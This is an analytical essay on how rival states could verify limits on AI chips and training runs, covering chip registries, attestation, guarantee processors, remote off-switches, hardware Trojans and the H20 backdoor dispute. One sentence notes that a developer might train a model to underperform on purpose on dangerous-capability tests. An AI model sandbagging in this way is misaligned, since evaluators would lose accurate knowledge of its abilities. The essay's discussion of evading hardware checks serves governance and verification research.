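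B would therefore want observers in the factory. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on security devices for AI chips, proposes an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Each major bloc would keep a representative at the plants that make the security devices, alongside cameras and strict access controls. Chips would travel between plants in packaging that shows if anyone has opened it. Inspectors would also test about one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 bad devices had got into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. Aarne and Petrie designed these measures mainly to keep faulty or sabotaged devices out of the supply, but observers who watch everything leave a plant can also count it.

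After that, B has to keep track of the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction, with exemptions for people who own only a few. Inspectors could then confirm that a chip that A had written off really was scrap. Sampling can show that registered chips have gone missing, but it can't detect chips that were never registered, so B needs the count at the factory to make the register complete.

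### When the factory is in the same country

Once the factory is in A, the production figures come from a company under A's authority instead of from an exporting country. B can still see the factory from space, but satellite images don't show how many working chips it produces.

Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that a control system could account for new chips, because the supply chain is concentrated. Their paper deliberately leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main difficulty when one state controls the chips, the cloud and the models. Their reasoning holds for American chips as long as Taiwan makes them and shares its records. It holds less well for Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC makes in China. It would fail if China no longer needed foreign memory or chipmaking machines and refused to admit inspectors.

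Existing chips are another problem. If B could track every new chip, it would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of an agreement. But Scher and Thiergart expect that first inventory to be difficult, because millions of chips are already in use and there is no central register. About 4.5 million of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count have no identified corporate owner, including 1.12 million that it attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unidentified. That would still be enough for about 60 clusters of the size Meta used.

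The longer governments wait to count chips at the factory, the less accurate an inventory will be. Chinese buyers received about 1.3 million AI chips from Nvidia's rivals in the first half of 2026. A 3 per cent error in that figure is 39,000 chips, and similar errors could build up every six months until factory counts begin. Governments could start keeping auditable production records now, before they agree on how the chips may be used.

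### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually train a large model in one or a few data centres because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Newer methods need much less communication between groups of chips, so the groups could be far apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds it unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that within a decade frontier training may no longer be physically detectable. It also discusses the internet scholar Milton Mueller's view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that a government could regulate it only by controlling all computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

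Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated training spread across sites too small to require registration and found that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit this way. No one has yet trained a model this way at the largest scales in the simulation, so the exact figures are uncertain.

MIRI's draft treaty would require anyone with a group of AI chips faster than 16 H100s, roughly the contents of two standard servers, to register it and accept monitoring. Satellites can reliably find only sites at least 625 times that size, so B couldn't use them to enforce the rule.

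After Rahman's work, MIRI added a limit on memory, because a group of chips with a lot of memory can hold a larger model even if it isn't very fast. Under the new definition, described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners must also register any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI said in April that breaking the rules would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, published in May, gives the same figure for sites but puts the extra cost at about 50 per cent. Rahman expects the limit to be a small burden on owners who follow the rules, because most research workstations and single servers would stay below it.

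Chip accounting works just as well against scattered sites as against a single large one. Sixty thousand missing chips create the same shortfall wherever they are, and spreading them out makes training less efficient, so a violator needs more of them. Each site also needs people to install and repair the equipment, so more people could report the operation. If inspectors find one site, evidence there may lead them to the others. MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret.

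Rahman gives lower ratings when the violator is a state. The paper rates a chip registry with location checks, the memory limit and short-notice inspections as moderately effective, whistleblower programmes as weak, and monitoring of internet traffic as very weak. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but says a competent adversary might defeat this, and suggests using intelligence agencies as an alternative. Governments could also lower the registration threshold further, but this would require more intrusive tracking.

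MIRI's confidence depends partly on the parties having found a very large share of existing chips at the start. If A has its own factories and nobody else has counted their output, B can't tell how large that share is. The weaker ratings therefore seem the better guide to a closed national stack.

### Intelligence and interviews

If A won't let anyone count its chips, B has to rely on its intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies rather than an international inspectorate, because states have spent decades building the skills and would not want to authorise a new organisation to spy on them. A third country with a weak intelligence service could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other.

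Intelligence is hard to use in public, however. If B's evidence comes from an intercepted message or a source in A's government, B may be unable to show it to other countries without losing the source. B would then need an inspection to get evidence that others can check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. A could still refuse entry, and B would have to decide how strongly the refusal suggests that A is hiding something.

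AI is also changing intelligence work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap, fill the information environment with noise and possibly weaken the security of electronic communications. It concludes that human sources will become more important. But it adds that security services may use AI to predict where a foreign intelligence officer will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

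Inspectors can interview staff openly if A agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question workers at the plants they inspect. An interviewer might ask engineers separately what they worked on in March, then compare their answers with the declared training runs. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to an agreed list to protect the developer's secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that better lie detection would make interviews more credible. Baker and colleagues agree it could help but decline to recommend developing it, because governments could easily abuse it.

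Interviews and tips are useful because many people usually know about a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A hidden site would also involve builders, electricians, guards and purchasing staff. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering. Lists from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how many people a future project will need, though data centres will still need people to build and maintain them.

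### What whistleblowers would risk

Whistleblower programmes have a good record in American finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules.

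Even so, reporting is dangerous. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and four of the 30 people received death threats. At least 87 per cent appeared to have a moral motive, which suggests that some people will speak up even without a reward. But every case led to a successful report, and 73 per cent took place in the United States. The sample excludes people whom a government silenced before they could tell anyone, so it probably understates the danger in A.

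At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a long-running fraud but could be too late for a training run lasting a few months. Half first reported to someone inside their own organisation, which in A could alert the people running the hidden site.

An SEC whistleblower relies on a regulator that can fine the company and pay the whistleblower part of the money, courts that can punish retaliation, and the freedom to leave. A's government would not fine itself for a violation it had ordered. It may control the courts that would hear a complaint about dismissal or arrest, and it can cancel the whistleblower's passport or threaten relatives who stay behind. Staff on secret American projects would have more legal protection than people in a country without independent courts, but they too could face prosecution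 for disclosing classified information to a foreign government.

Baker and colleagues propose that A regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that B has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so A couldn't tell from a visit who had reported something. The conversations would cover only agreed subjects, and staff could check A's declarations about their own work. These meetings offer the most protection, but they need A's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a method that B can use without A's approval, which is true of a single tip but not of these meetings.

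MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, suppliers, officials and family members as well as employees. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including imprisonment and restrictions on movement, and offer asylum, safe-conduct documents and help with secure travel. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement.

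These promises are worth having, but A would have to keep most of them. If A arrested an engineer on an unrelated charge, B could accuse it of a second violation but couldn't get the engineer out. Asylum helps only those who reach another country, and someone with parents or children in A may not want it. B shouldn't treat a lack of reports as good evidence that A has no hidden site, because frightened staff would also stay silent. It also shouldn't ask people to take this risk for information it could get from a factory count.

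The safest sources are people A can't easily reach, such as former employees who have settled abroad with their families and staff of foreign suppliers. A closed national stack leaves fewer of them. An engineer in Malaysia who reports a data centre's Chinese customer doesn't live under Chinese law, but if the customer moves its work home, most of the people who know about it will be in China.

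## What could AI chips report about their own use?

If the people who know about A's data centres are afraid to talk, B will want evidence from the machines. Some AI chips can already provide remote attestation, a signed report that someone in another country can check. The report identifies the chip and the low-level software it started with. It does not show whether A's developer tested its model before release or trained a larger one, so researchers have proposed chips that would keep fuller records.

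### How remote attestation works

On a current Nvidia chip, attestation works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. This key, with the hardware that guards it, is the root of trust, and every later step depends on it.
2. When the chip starts, its hardware takes a hash of the firmware and driver software as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
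3. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and its measurements. The number is new each time, so the owner can't pass off an old report as a fresh one.
4. The checker confirms that the signature is genuine, that the maker has not revoked the certificate, and that the measurements match the values expected for approved software.

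Intel, whose processors often sit beside Nvidia's chips, calls the expected values "golden measurements". Nvidia supplies them and runs a service that makes the comparison. According to its privacy notice, Nvidia collects the internet address and unique identity of each chip that uses the service, so an American company learns something about where its chips are running.

A valid report is strong evidence of a few narrow facts, namely that a chip with a genuine key started with particular software in a particular mode. In *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, the check establishes that a chip is a real Nvidia Hopper chip with its protected mode switched on. Such a report would help B confirm that a chip on A's list exists and is running firmware both sides have approved.

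Attestation would not show B what the chip computed after starting up, how many operations it performed or whose model it was running. The approved software could also have flaws. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough. Attestation also covers only the chips A has declared.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have tried to extend attestation to training. The chips' keys sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs all the code and data that the developer loads for training. An auditor with the complete logs can check that the developer ran that code on that data. This comes much closer to what B needs, but the auditor has to see the developer's secrets unless someone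 automates the check. The developer can also do other work on the same chips without using the logging software.

### What today's chips can attest

Companies mostly use attestation together with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing the work inside. A hospital could use one to run a model on patients' records in a rented data centre. Before sending the records, it would ask for an attestation that the protection was on.

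Ordinary processors had such protected areas before AI chips did. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, date Nvidia's version for AI chips to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In April 2025 it was still an early-access product that worked only within a single server. It can now protect work spread over several AI chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran protected models on eight B200 chips in one server, with encryption on the links between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, is therefore out of date in describing Nvidia's version as unable to protect such work.

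According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack, which holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. A training run the size of Meta's for Llama 3.1 would still fill more than 200 of these racks, and B would want evidence that covered all of them and the network between them. In June, Nvidia gave a talk at the CC Summit (2026) on its method for linking several servers. One of the challenges it named was attesting dozens of chips and switches as a single system.

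Chinese customers can buy this kind of protection too. Alibaba Cloud offers attestation for AI chips and instructs users to compare the results with reference values from the chip's vendor.

The protection slows the work down, though often not by much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with it on and off. Inference slowed by 1 to 3 per cent when they had configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent with some standard software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because the chips had to encrypt what they sent one another. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could bear an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with support from top leaders. By that guide, developers could accept protected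 training under a treaty that leaders care about, but few companies would choose it for verification alone.

These products are designed to hide a customer's work, which is what B wants to learn about. In the protected mode, Nvidia turns off the tools that trace a chip's activity because the traces could leak secrets. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) add in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-evident log of its use, and that B could not rely on the chip's ordinary counters if A controlled the server. They tried to measure a chip's activity without trusted hardware, by sending it timed calculations and inferring from the delays how busy it was. The delays reflected real activity, but the researchers treat them as clues, not proof.

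### Logging the weights

The best-known plan for fuller records predates most of these products. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check large training runs by their own companies or by other states.

Each chip's firmware would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory at unpredictable moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's main example, and record a hash of that copy. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the data in order and the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of owners, read their hashes and ask for the transcript of the training run behind each one. They could read the hashes at the data centre, or the developer could send the servers to a neutral site.

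The weights at any point in training are the almost unique result of the data and settings that produced them, so a false transcript should be hard to invent. To check a transcript, the two sides would rerun a few short stretches of the training on a small cluster of chips that both trusted. The weights should come out the same, apart from slight differences due to the hardware. The developer's data would never leave that cluster. The two sides could also run agreed tests on the finished model there, which would show B how the model scored but not whether A's developer had tested it before release.

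Inspectors can leave most chips alone, because a big run uses many chips and a single incriminating snapshot is enough. For a probability *p* of catching the run, Shavit calculates that in each monitoring period they need to inspect at least

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

chips, where

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)]

H is the agreed limit on a training run, in operations. The formula covers runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation. T is the number of days the run spends beyond the limit, *a* is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The first bracket in *q* is therefore the share of the developer's chips needed for the part of the run beyond the limit. The second is the chance that a given chip took a snapshot during the Tₘ-day monitoring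 period, if it takes *f* snapshots a day on average.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, training runs are limited to about 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors check chips every month and want a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation. The developer could do the illegal part of a run in a year on 314 chips, and inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month, to have that chance of catching it. They would need to examine only 60 a year if the limit were about 10²⁶ operations, but 24,300, almost a quarter of the developer's stock, if it were the size of the training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

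A government could spread a run over several companies, so Shavit suggests treating them as a single prover. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the paper estimates about 232,000 checks a year at a limit of 10²⁵. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about twice as many frontier chips as the paper assumed, which would roughly double the work. A limit of 10²⁶ would cut it by 90%.

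The plan needs a manageable number of inspectors, but it also needs a reliable way to recognise a false transcript, which nobody had in 2023. Researchers had already defeated early versions of the test, and Shavit left a provably secure one to future work. The firmware also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one. The guarantee would then exclude any chips that A did not allow B to monitor, which is a large exception for a government worried about a secret training run.

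### A second processor beside the chip

A more ambitious idea is to seal an AI chip in a box with another processor that monitors it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such devices flexHEGs. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work, which began with a concept by co-author David Dalrymple.

A guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip, sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of the chip's internal activity. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its reports. Designers could also make the device destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

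As the chip works, the guarantee processor issues signed receipts. If three chips contribute to one step of a training run, their receipts record how many operations each performed. The next device adds these up and passes on the total with the result. At the end, B might see only a statement that training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without the exact figure or any detail of the method. The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. If the receipts for a whole data centre added up to all the work its chips could have done in a month, they would show that those chips had no time for an undeclared run.

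Software updates can change what the device checks. The device might have to install an update every three months or stop working, and it would accept only updates signed by approved parties, which could range from the owner alone to a group of governments. Updates are a sensible way to deal with AI changing faster than treaties, although each one would need the same scrutiny as the original software.

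Chips still couldn't report some things. When a model searches a program for security holes, for example, the guarantee processor can't determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about tests of dangerous abilities. The device could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score, and researchers have already built a prototype using existing trusted execution environments. But the developer might have trained the model to do badly on purpose, which is still very hard to detect.

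The enclosure could be as difficult as the software. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under the main American standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines make these devices, and Petrie and Aarne don't know how well they would resist an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out a lot of heat and leave some way to deal with broken parts.

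### Chips that report and chips that refuse

A guarantee processor can report a forbidden training run, or it can stop the run. Petrie and colleagues set out several versions.

- With verification only, the owner can run anything and can use the device to prove what it ran.
- With a binding commitment, the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and can't remove it early.
- With a shared ruleset, the device blocks work that breaks rules set by others, such as a limit on training.
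- With an operating licence, the chip does certain work, or any work at all, only while some authority keeps renewing its permission.

Some researchers argue that an expiring licence is the only dependable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block a "stop" message. One scheme from RAND would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence ran out.

Blocking prevents a violation instead of exposing it afterwards, which would matter against a terrorist group that doesn't fear punishment or a state powerful enough to ignore it. But whoever controls the licences can use them for other purposes. A government might switch off a rival's chips during a trade dispute, or those of a domestic company that had displeased it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the main obstacle to remote disablement as political, since many states would refuse to give a few chip-making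 countries that power over them.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve any rule, and that some basic kinds of work should always be allowed on the chips. Baker and colleagues also want more than one party to approve any enforcement. But if every major state must approve a change, any of them can block an urgent one. Mistakes in the list of permitted work would also be hard to correct, because the list has to stay in effect when updates stop.

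Blocking seems to offer little to two countries that each make their own chips. Neither is likely to let the other hold its licences, and Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip-making state could leave the arrangement gradually by producing ordinary chips again. Reporting would give B the early warning it mainly wants, and it is also easier to build. Petrie and Aarne think a reporting device needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, while a blocking device has to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the controls.

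Petrie and colleagues also argue that reporting alone gives states no new coercive power. That seems too reassuring. A government that could order every company to hand over signed records of its computing would know much more about its citizens' work than it does now, even if it couldn't turn anything off.

### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to deployment. Those it rates as deployable today, such as cloud billing records, power meters and physical inspections, need no new function in the chip. The table shows its ratings for the functions that do involve the chip.

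| Rating in April 2026 | Chip functions | Position since then, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | None | Outside records, meters and inspections have to do the work |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software; attestation based on commercial products | Nvidia now requires location checks from some foreign customers |
| Needing research and development | Counting operations; attesting a whole training job; proof of training; flexHEG reports; attestation that can resist a state; off-switches | Working prototypes of the full function |
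| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties sign; built-in limits on the links between chips | A clear way to build them |

The third row contains most of what an agreement between rivals would need. Counting operations matters most there, because any limit on the size of training runs depends on it. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But engineers designed them to find faults, and they would be the weakest option against a determined cheat. The taxonomy suggests using them to regulate cooperative companies at home, and using enclosed guarantee processors for checks between states.

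On-chip counting would take between 18 months and four years to develop, according to an estimate cited in the taxonomy, and another four years to become common enough. If work had started in April 2026, it would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for flexHEG parts built into AI chips to displace older hardware in frontier development. Adding parts to existing servers or changing their firmware would be faster but somewhat less secure. In an agreement between the United States and China, both Nvidia and Huawei would have to make the changes. Until then, B would need another way to check the chips that A had already installed.

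### When the prover owns the building

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some current protections, including Nvidia's. Nvidia doesn't promise to stop advanced physical attacks, and Monfared and colleagues conclude that its protected mode is not enough against a well-resourced opponent.

This is a smaller problem for the products' intended customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that trusted execution environments defend against hostile software, so a user has to judge separately whether the machine's location is safe. A hospital protecting patients' records can rely on the cloud company's guards and reputation for physical security. In a closed national stack, A's side employs the guards, and its engineers can work on a server for as long as they like. If they extracted a chip's key, B could receive a false report with a valid signature.

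Altering thousands of chips is much harder than altering one in a laboratory, though, and the taxonomy describes it as economically implausible even for a capable state. Aarne and Petrie point out that someone evading a limit on training would have to compromise many devices, whereas someone stealing a protected model might need to compromise only one. So chip reports could be good enough to help rule out a large secret training run on A's declared chips before they were good enough to protect A's most valuable model on a server in another country.

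B would still have to send inspectors, even though the chips could send their logs remotely. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find, and includes inspections for that reason. The taxonomy likewise recommends the IAEA's standard for seals, which requires tampering to leave evidence but not to be impossible. This works against a government that wants to look compliant, but one that no longer cared could stop sending reports, and B would at least know that something had changed.

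Inspectors looking for damage would probably miss a weakness already present when the chip left the factory. The taxonomy classes such a weakness as the more serious threat from a state, because a single change to the design or the production line could affect every chip.

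## Can a state trust chips that its rival designed or made?

In a closed national stack, the people who could make such a change also certify the chips. A's chip company designs the processor, writes its firmware, installs its secret key and issues the matching certificate. A foundry under the same government manufactures it. When B receives a validly signed report from one of these chips, it learns only that A's industry has certified its own chip.

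*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this reliance on the manufacturer as a serious limitation of current trusted execution environments. Most customers can accept it. For example, a hospital that doubts its cloud provider can still rely on Nvidia's certificate, because Nvidia has no obvious reason to help the provider cheat. But B can't find a similarly disinterested party anywhere in A's supply chain.

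The designer and the foundry are normally separate companies, and each has some reason to object if the other adds something to the chip. But if A's government has ordered both to cooperate, neither will report the other. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, mainly in design and manufacture, and A would control both. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), engineers can build such circuits to stay inactive during ordinary tests and activate only under rare conditions. B could run one of A's chips for months, see nothing wrong, and still not know whether its reports would be accurate when it mattered.

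Even if A is honest, it can't easily prove that its chips contain nothing hidden, as Nvidia found in 2025 when the Chinese government asked it to do something similar.

### The dispute over the H20

B might prefer to install its own devices in A's data centres. A would then worry that these might leak its secrets, as with the sealed equipment for inspecting warheads. It would also want to be sure that the devices couldn't stop its chips from working.

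Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to fit within American export limits for China. The Trump administration blocked its sale, then allowed it again in mid-July 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the H20 and turn it off remotely, and demanded an explanation of its "backdoor safety risks". According to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), the regulator also asked for supporting material and cited American proposals for tracking exported chips.

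Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reported. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post argues that a secret way to disable a chip would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found basic flaws. The post doesn't mention China or the H20, but MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) connects it to the summons. A regulator could not have checked any of the post's claims against the chip.

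Nvidia had no obvious alternative to what it sent. Sending its full design would have exposed its most valuable secrets, and the regulator would still have had to confirm that the chips on sale matched that design.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Beijing later favoured domestic chips more broadly.

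The Chinese government also wanted to help Huawei, so it had a reason to accuse Nvidia whether or not officials believed the accusation. But it was stricter about sensitive work than about online shopping, and it would have had little reason to be if it cared only about its own chipmakers. Protection of domestic industry and fear of sabotage probably both played a part, and either would make Beijing reluctant to accept an American monitoring device.

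American proposals since then have given Chinese officials more to cite. In September 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) described chips with many built-in security blocks that would stop the chip from working without a valid licence. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would allow tracking mechanisms in a chip's software, firmware or hardware (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In July 2026 Beijing denounced that bill and two others as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

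Nvidia's position has also moved. Its 2025 post contrasted hard-wired controls with optional monitoring software, used "with the user's knowledge and consent". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced location-checking software called Fleet Intelligence that December and now requires some foreign cloud companies to use it. Fleet Intelligence is neither secret nor a kill switch, so the company hasn't contradicted its denial. But a customer who accepted the 2025 assurances now has to consider what Washington or Nvidia might require next year, and can't learn that by inspecting today's chip.

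China would find a verification device harder to accept than the H20, because the device would openly send information to foreigners, and Chinese officials suspected the H20 of doing so secretly. The United States would be at least as wary of Chinese equipment. It has kept Huawei's products out of its telecoms networks for years because it fears spying, and it would be unlikely to accept a Huawei processor beside every chip in a Google data centre.

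### Agreeing on a design

Most published remedies focus on establishing trust in the parts that produce the evidence, such as the guarantee processor in a flexHEG and the enclosure around it, rather than in the whole AI chip. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways for rivals to agree on a design for these parts.

They could start with an existing design and open it to inspection. This seems cheap and quick, but commercial security features often depend on the rest of a company's proprietary chip, and they were designed to resist weaker attackers. Companies also hurry new chips to market, and buyers can rarely judge their security. Aarne and Petrie prefer components from open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for roots of trust that anyone can study. These projects have small budgets, which governments could easily increase.

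Publication doesn't remove every suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. DES, from the 1970s, relied on tables of numbers that its designers did not fully explain. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered that the tables protected DES against a method of attack that was not public when DES was designed. The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method of generating random numbers. In 2007 researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a way to predict its output, and NIST withdrew it in 2014. Anyone could read both specifications, but it took years to find out which suspicion was justified.

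A joint design would deal with this by making engineers from both sides justify every choice as they made it. If A's engineers could not explain why the constant they wanted was better than another, B's engineers could refuse it. Aarne and Petrie think a new design might be especially necessary for the secure enclosure. Mathematicians can prove some properties of software and of a processor's logic, but nobody can prove in the same way that a casing will resist a skilled attacker. But a joint design needs long, detailed cooperation between governments that don't trust each other, and both would learn exactly how the enclosure works, including where it is weakest.

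Governments that can't cooperate that closely could use redundant security processors. Each bloc would design and make its own to the same specification, and all the data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. Each bloc could trust the result because of its own processor. A third country could trust it too, provided it didn't think the two blocs were colluding.

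This arrangement still requires both sides to trust the enclosure that protects the mechanism for comparing outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The extra parts might raise the overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which they don't consider fatal. Reliability may be a bigger problem. A fault in either processor would lock an expensive AI chip, and if that happened to hundreds of A's chips during a crisis, A might not believe it was an accident.

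In a cheaper variant, each bloc would make the enclosures for the other's chips. B would then have a strong reason to build an enclosure that A couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors, because B could deliberately add a flaw that let it restrict A's chips, as Chinese officials feared with the H20.

### Checking what the factory made

A factory may not follow the design, even if the design is perfect. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers examine a random sample of finished devices. The testers would check that each device behaves as expected, try to trigger its defences against tampering, and photograph the circuits of some devices in great detail.

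Let *p* be the share of devices in the sample, *n* the number of bad devices, and *r* the chance that a test recognises a bad device. The chance of catching at least one is then

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

If testers sample one device in every thousand and their test always recognises a bad one, they have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad devices. The chance is 99 per cent if there are 5,000 bad devices and less than 10 per cent if there are 100. It is also less than 10 per cent for 1,000 bad devices if the test recognises only one in ten of them. Sampling therefore works only with good tests, and it helps most with rules that someone could break only by altering thousands of devices, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

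Inspecting a sample of devices doesn't help with a flaw in the approved design, because every device in the sample will match that design. Even checking for a match is difficult. Baker and colleagues list determining whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the written design as an open research problem. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion transistors, so a small security processor would be much more realistic to check.

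The examination also destroys the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, points out that this makes the examiner's verdict hard to check. If B announced that it had found a hidden circuit, A could accuse B of inventing it, and there would be no intact chip to settle the matter. Experts from both countries could open more chips from the same batch together, but this would help only if the flaw was common. The participants did not find a solution.

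Watching production would reduce the need to rely on samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest using cameras and resident observers, and locking some of the factory's machines so that they can make only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorises another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor. Each processor would go to a randomly chosen testing site and then to a randomly chosen customer, so that a factory that had produced a bad batch could not steer it to a particular data centre. Outside researchers would also receive randomly selected devices to attack.

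*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists factory inspections as a measure governments might need, to limit the number of chips and to confirm that new ones contain the agreed mechanisms.

Letting observers in would expose A's manufacturing methods, which are among a chip company's most important secrets. SMIC would have a particular reason to refuse American observers, who would see how it makes advanced chips despite American export controls. Aarne and Petrie want background checks on factory staff to look for links to intelligence agencies, but in a closed stack A's government would hold most of the records needed for those checks. Supervision at the factory also wouldn't help with chips that A has already installed.

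*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats to chips from design through manufacture and the existing defences, and concludes that "no single technique provides sufficient protection". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites this as a finding about highly capable adversaries, and adds that updates cannot fix flaws introduced at these stages once the chips are in use.

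Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips that could do the most harm if compromised. Three independent checks that each catch half of all bad batches would together catch seven out of eight. But the checks would not be independent if A's officials could interfere with all three, and B would have to assume that they might.

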